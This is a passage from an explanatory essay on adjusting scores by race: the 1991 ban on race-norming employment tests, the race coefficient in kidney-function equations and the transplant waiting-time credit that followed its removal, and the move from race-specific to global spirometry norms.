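She also accuses the committee of understating the test's validity, which would make adjustment seem more necessary and less harmful to prediction than it is. Later research weakens this point. According to HumRRO, a personnel research organisation, work led by Paul Sackett found that earlier studies had overestimated how well cognitive tests and many other selection methods predict performance. Even if the validity were higher, under the assumptions of the table above, using percentiles would still reduce the overall correlation by about 7.5%. At a within-group correlation of 0.5, the overall correlation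 would fall from 0.53 to 0.49.

Congress banned the norming of job tests by race in 1991. By Gottfredson's account, staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had been pressing large companies to norm their tests this way, and the committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill that the president vetoed. When this became public, the sponsors of the next bill agreed to the ban, which passed with support from both parties.

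Section 106, as printed in EEOC's *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991), makes it unlawful to adjust scores, use different cut-offs "or otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies to selection, referral and promotion, with no exception for partial adjustment or for correcting a proven bias in the test. It clearly covers quantile repair of a test score by race or sex, and the equivalent method of setting a separate cut-off for each group. The section leaves open whether a score that a model computes from an application form counts as a test.

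The same Act kept employers liable for tests that produce unequal results unless the tests are job-related and necessary for the business. Some psychologists turned to banding, which treats scores as equal when they differ by less than measurement error might explain. Gottfredson calculates that a band on one common test is 0.96 standard deviations wide, about the size of the gap between black and white applicants. Like a group-blind map, banding doesn't use race in scoring, but it closes most of the gap only if the employer then picks minority applicants first within the band.

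### The race term in kidney estimates

Doctors usually use the level of creatinine in the blood, a waste product that the kidneys remove, to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. This estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail. For years the standard equations used creatinine, age, sex and whether the patient was black. The widely used 2009 equation multiplied a black patient's estimate by 1.159.

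Its developers had found that black study participants filtered blood faster than others with the same creatinine level. The usual explanation was greater muscle mass, since muscle produces creatinine. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, as judged against a filtration rate that a laboratory can measure directly. It was not meant to give black and white patients the same distribution of results. If the claimed difference was real, it was the kind of distortion that a group-specific map should remove.

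Direct measurements partly support the claim. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared estimates from several equations with measured kidney filtration rates, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

| Equation | Typical error, black participants | Typical error, others |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
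| 2009 equation without the race term | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The race term overcorrected, but deleting it produced a larger error in the opposite direction. Refitting the equation without race split the error between the groups, but the gap between them stayed almost unchanged at about 7.5. An equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex cannot be right on average for both groups in these data. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, to a creatinine equation without race made the estimates more accurate and the groups' errors more alike.

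Critics objected that race is a social category and a crude stand-in for muscle mass, and that one factor cannot fit everyone recorded as black. They also pointed to the effects of the higher estimates on access to care. US patients can begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant before dialysis once their eGFR is 20 or less. Under the 2009 equation, a black patient reached 20 only when the same equation without the race term gave 17.3. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system whose researchers studied the consequences, says the equations contributed to delays in referral to kidney specialists and placement on transplant waiting lists.

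The harm from an error depends on the decision. An estimate of kidney function that is too high delays a transplant, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. The same coefficient was used for all of these decisions, just as several model builders would use the same mapped dataset.

### What removing the term did for patients

National guidelines dropped the race term in 2021, and the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, barred it starting July 27, 2022. The change alone had little immediate effect. In the following six months, programmes added 6,629 black candidates to the kidney waiting list, compared with 6,605 in the six months before, according to HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available*. The number of transplants for black candidates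 also changed little.

A second policy had more effect. From January 2023, the OPTN required hospitals to search the records of black candidates already on the list and credit them with the time they would have gained under a race-free estimate. A candidate qualified if an old result was above 20 with the race term and 20 or less without it (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 21,000 candidates received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years.

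A March 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates (HealthDay, 2026). For black patients, the policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings, according to the American Kidney Fund. The design is quasi-experimental, so other changes over the same period could account for part of the rise. A separate analysis by Schold, described by CU Anschutz, found that 32% of black candidates' listings received extra time and that these candidates had a significantly higher rate of transplants from deceased donors.

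Kidneys from deceased donors are scarce, so moving one person up the list delays somebody else. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other candidates, HCPLive (2026) reports. That result is compatible with a small loss spread over many people, and the overall number of transplants was also rising slightly. ConsultantLive has since reported that transplant rates are declining. The effect of a one-time credit would probably shrink as the people who received it leave the list.

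Many patients whom the old equation had harmed received no extra waiting time, because the remedy depended on old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible black patients at one hospital. By April 2024, 109 had received extra waiting time, and 104 could not because the necessary results were missing. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. An institution that uses a group-specific map in its decisions would need to keep each person's original values to be able to undo it later.

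### Separate norms for lung function

In spirometry, a patient blows into a device that records how much air comes out and how quickly. A doctor compares the result with the value expected of a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Until recently, the doctor also used a separate norm for the patient's race. Average lung volumes are lower in black than in white reference samples, so a black patient could have a lower volume than a white patient and still count as normal.

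Suppose the norm for expected lung volume is 4.0 litres for white patients and 3.4 litres for black patients. A patient who blows 3.0 litres reaches 75% of the white norm and 88% of the black norm, so a doctor who treats 80% as the lower limit would diagnose a problem only under the white norm. This is the same conversion used for the job test, with healthy people of the patient's own race as the reference group. But an applicant with a low job test score loses an opportunity, while a patient with a low lung reading can be entitled to treatment or disability pay. Raising the lower-scoring group's results therefore helped black job seekers but could leave black patients undiagnosed.

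Defenders of separate norms argued that the groups differ for biological reasons. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* agrees that genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function, but adds that race is no substitute for ancestry and that environmental exposures also matter. If polluted air or poor housing lowered the volumes in the black reference sample, the separate norm treated preventable damage as normal. Comparing the groups' average volumes can't separate genetic from environmental causes.

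In 2022, researchers from the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published GLI Global, a single set of equations that the American Thoracic Society recommended in 2023. It is a weighted average of the older race-specific equations, much as a barycentre averages the groups' distributions, but it leaves each patient's measurement unchanged. Every patient is compared with the same norm, so the results again show the gap that the separate norms had hidden.

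At Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, where most of the patients studied were black, switching to the GLI equations raised the proportion of tests with at least one abnormal result by 18%, to nearly three quarters. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that the change was largest among black patients and that more than 40% of tests received a different overall interpretation. The size of the effect also depends on which norms a hospital used before.

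In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated that removing race adjustment in the United States could raise disability payments to black veterans by more than $1 billion a year and reduce those to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. However, the resulting lower readings for black patients can also disqualify them from jobs that require good lung function or make surgeons reluctant to operate on them.

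Most specialists have accepted the change. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a national survey of mainly academic lung doctors, only 9% would have kept race-specific equations alone. However, *From Recommendation to Reality* found that only about half of surveyed clinicians could correctly answer two questions about how the new equations change the results. The reform is also incomplete, because the norms for total lung volume and for how well the lungs absorb gas are still based only on data from European populations. Beyond lung testing, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have dropped race-based tools.

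These studies mostly count changed diagnoses and do not follow patients to see whether the new diagnoses improved their health. Diao and colleagues came closest to testing the equations against outcomes. They found that the old and new equations predicted respiratory symptoms, new lung disease and death about equally well. Adjusting for race therefore added little to predicting who would fall ill, which weakens the medical case for separate norms. The finding doesn't show that the new norm sets the limit of normal correctly for either group.
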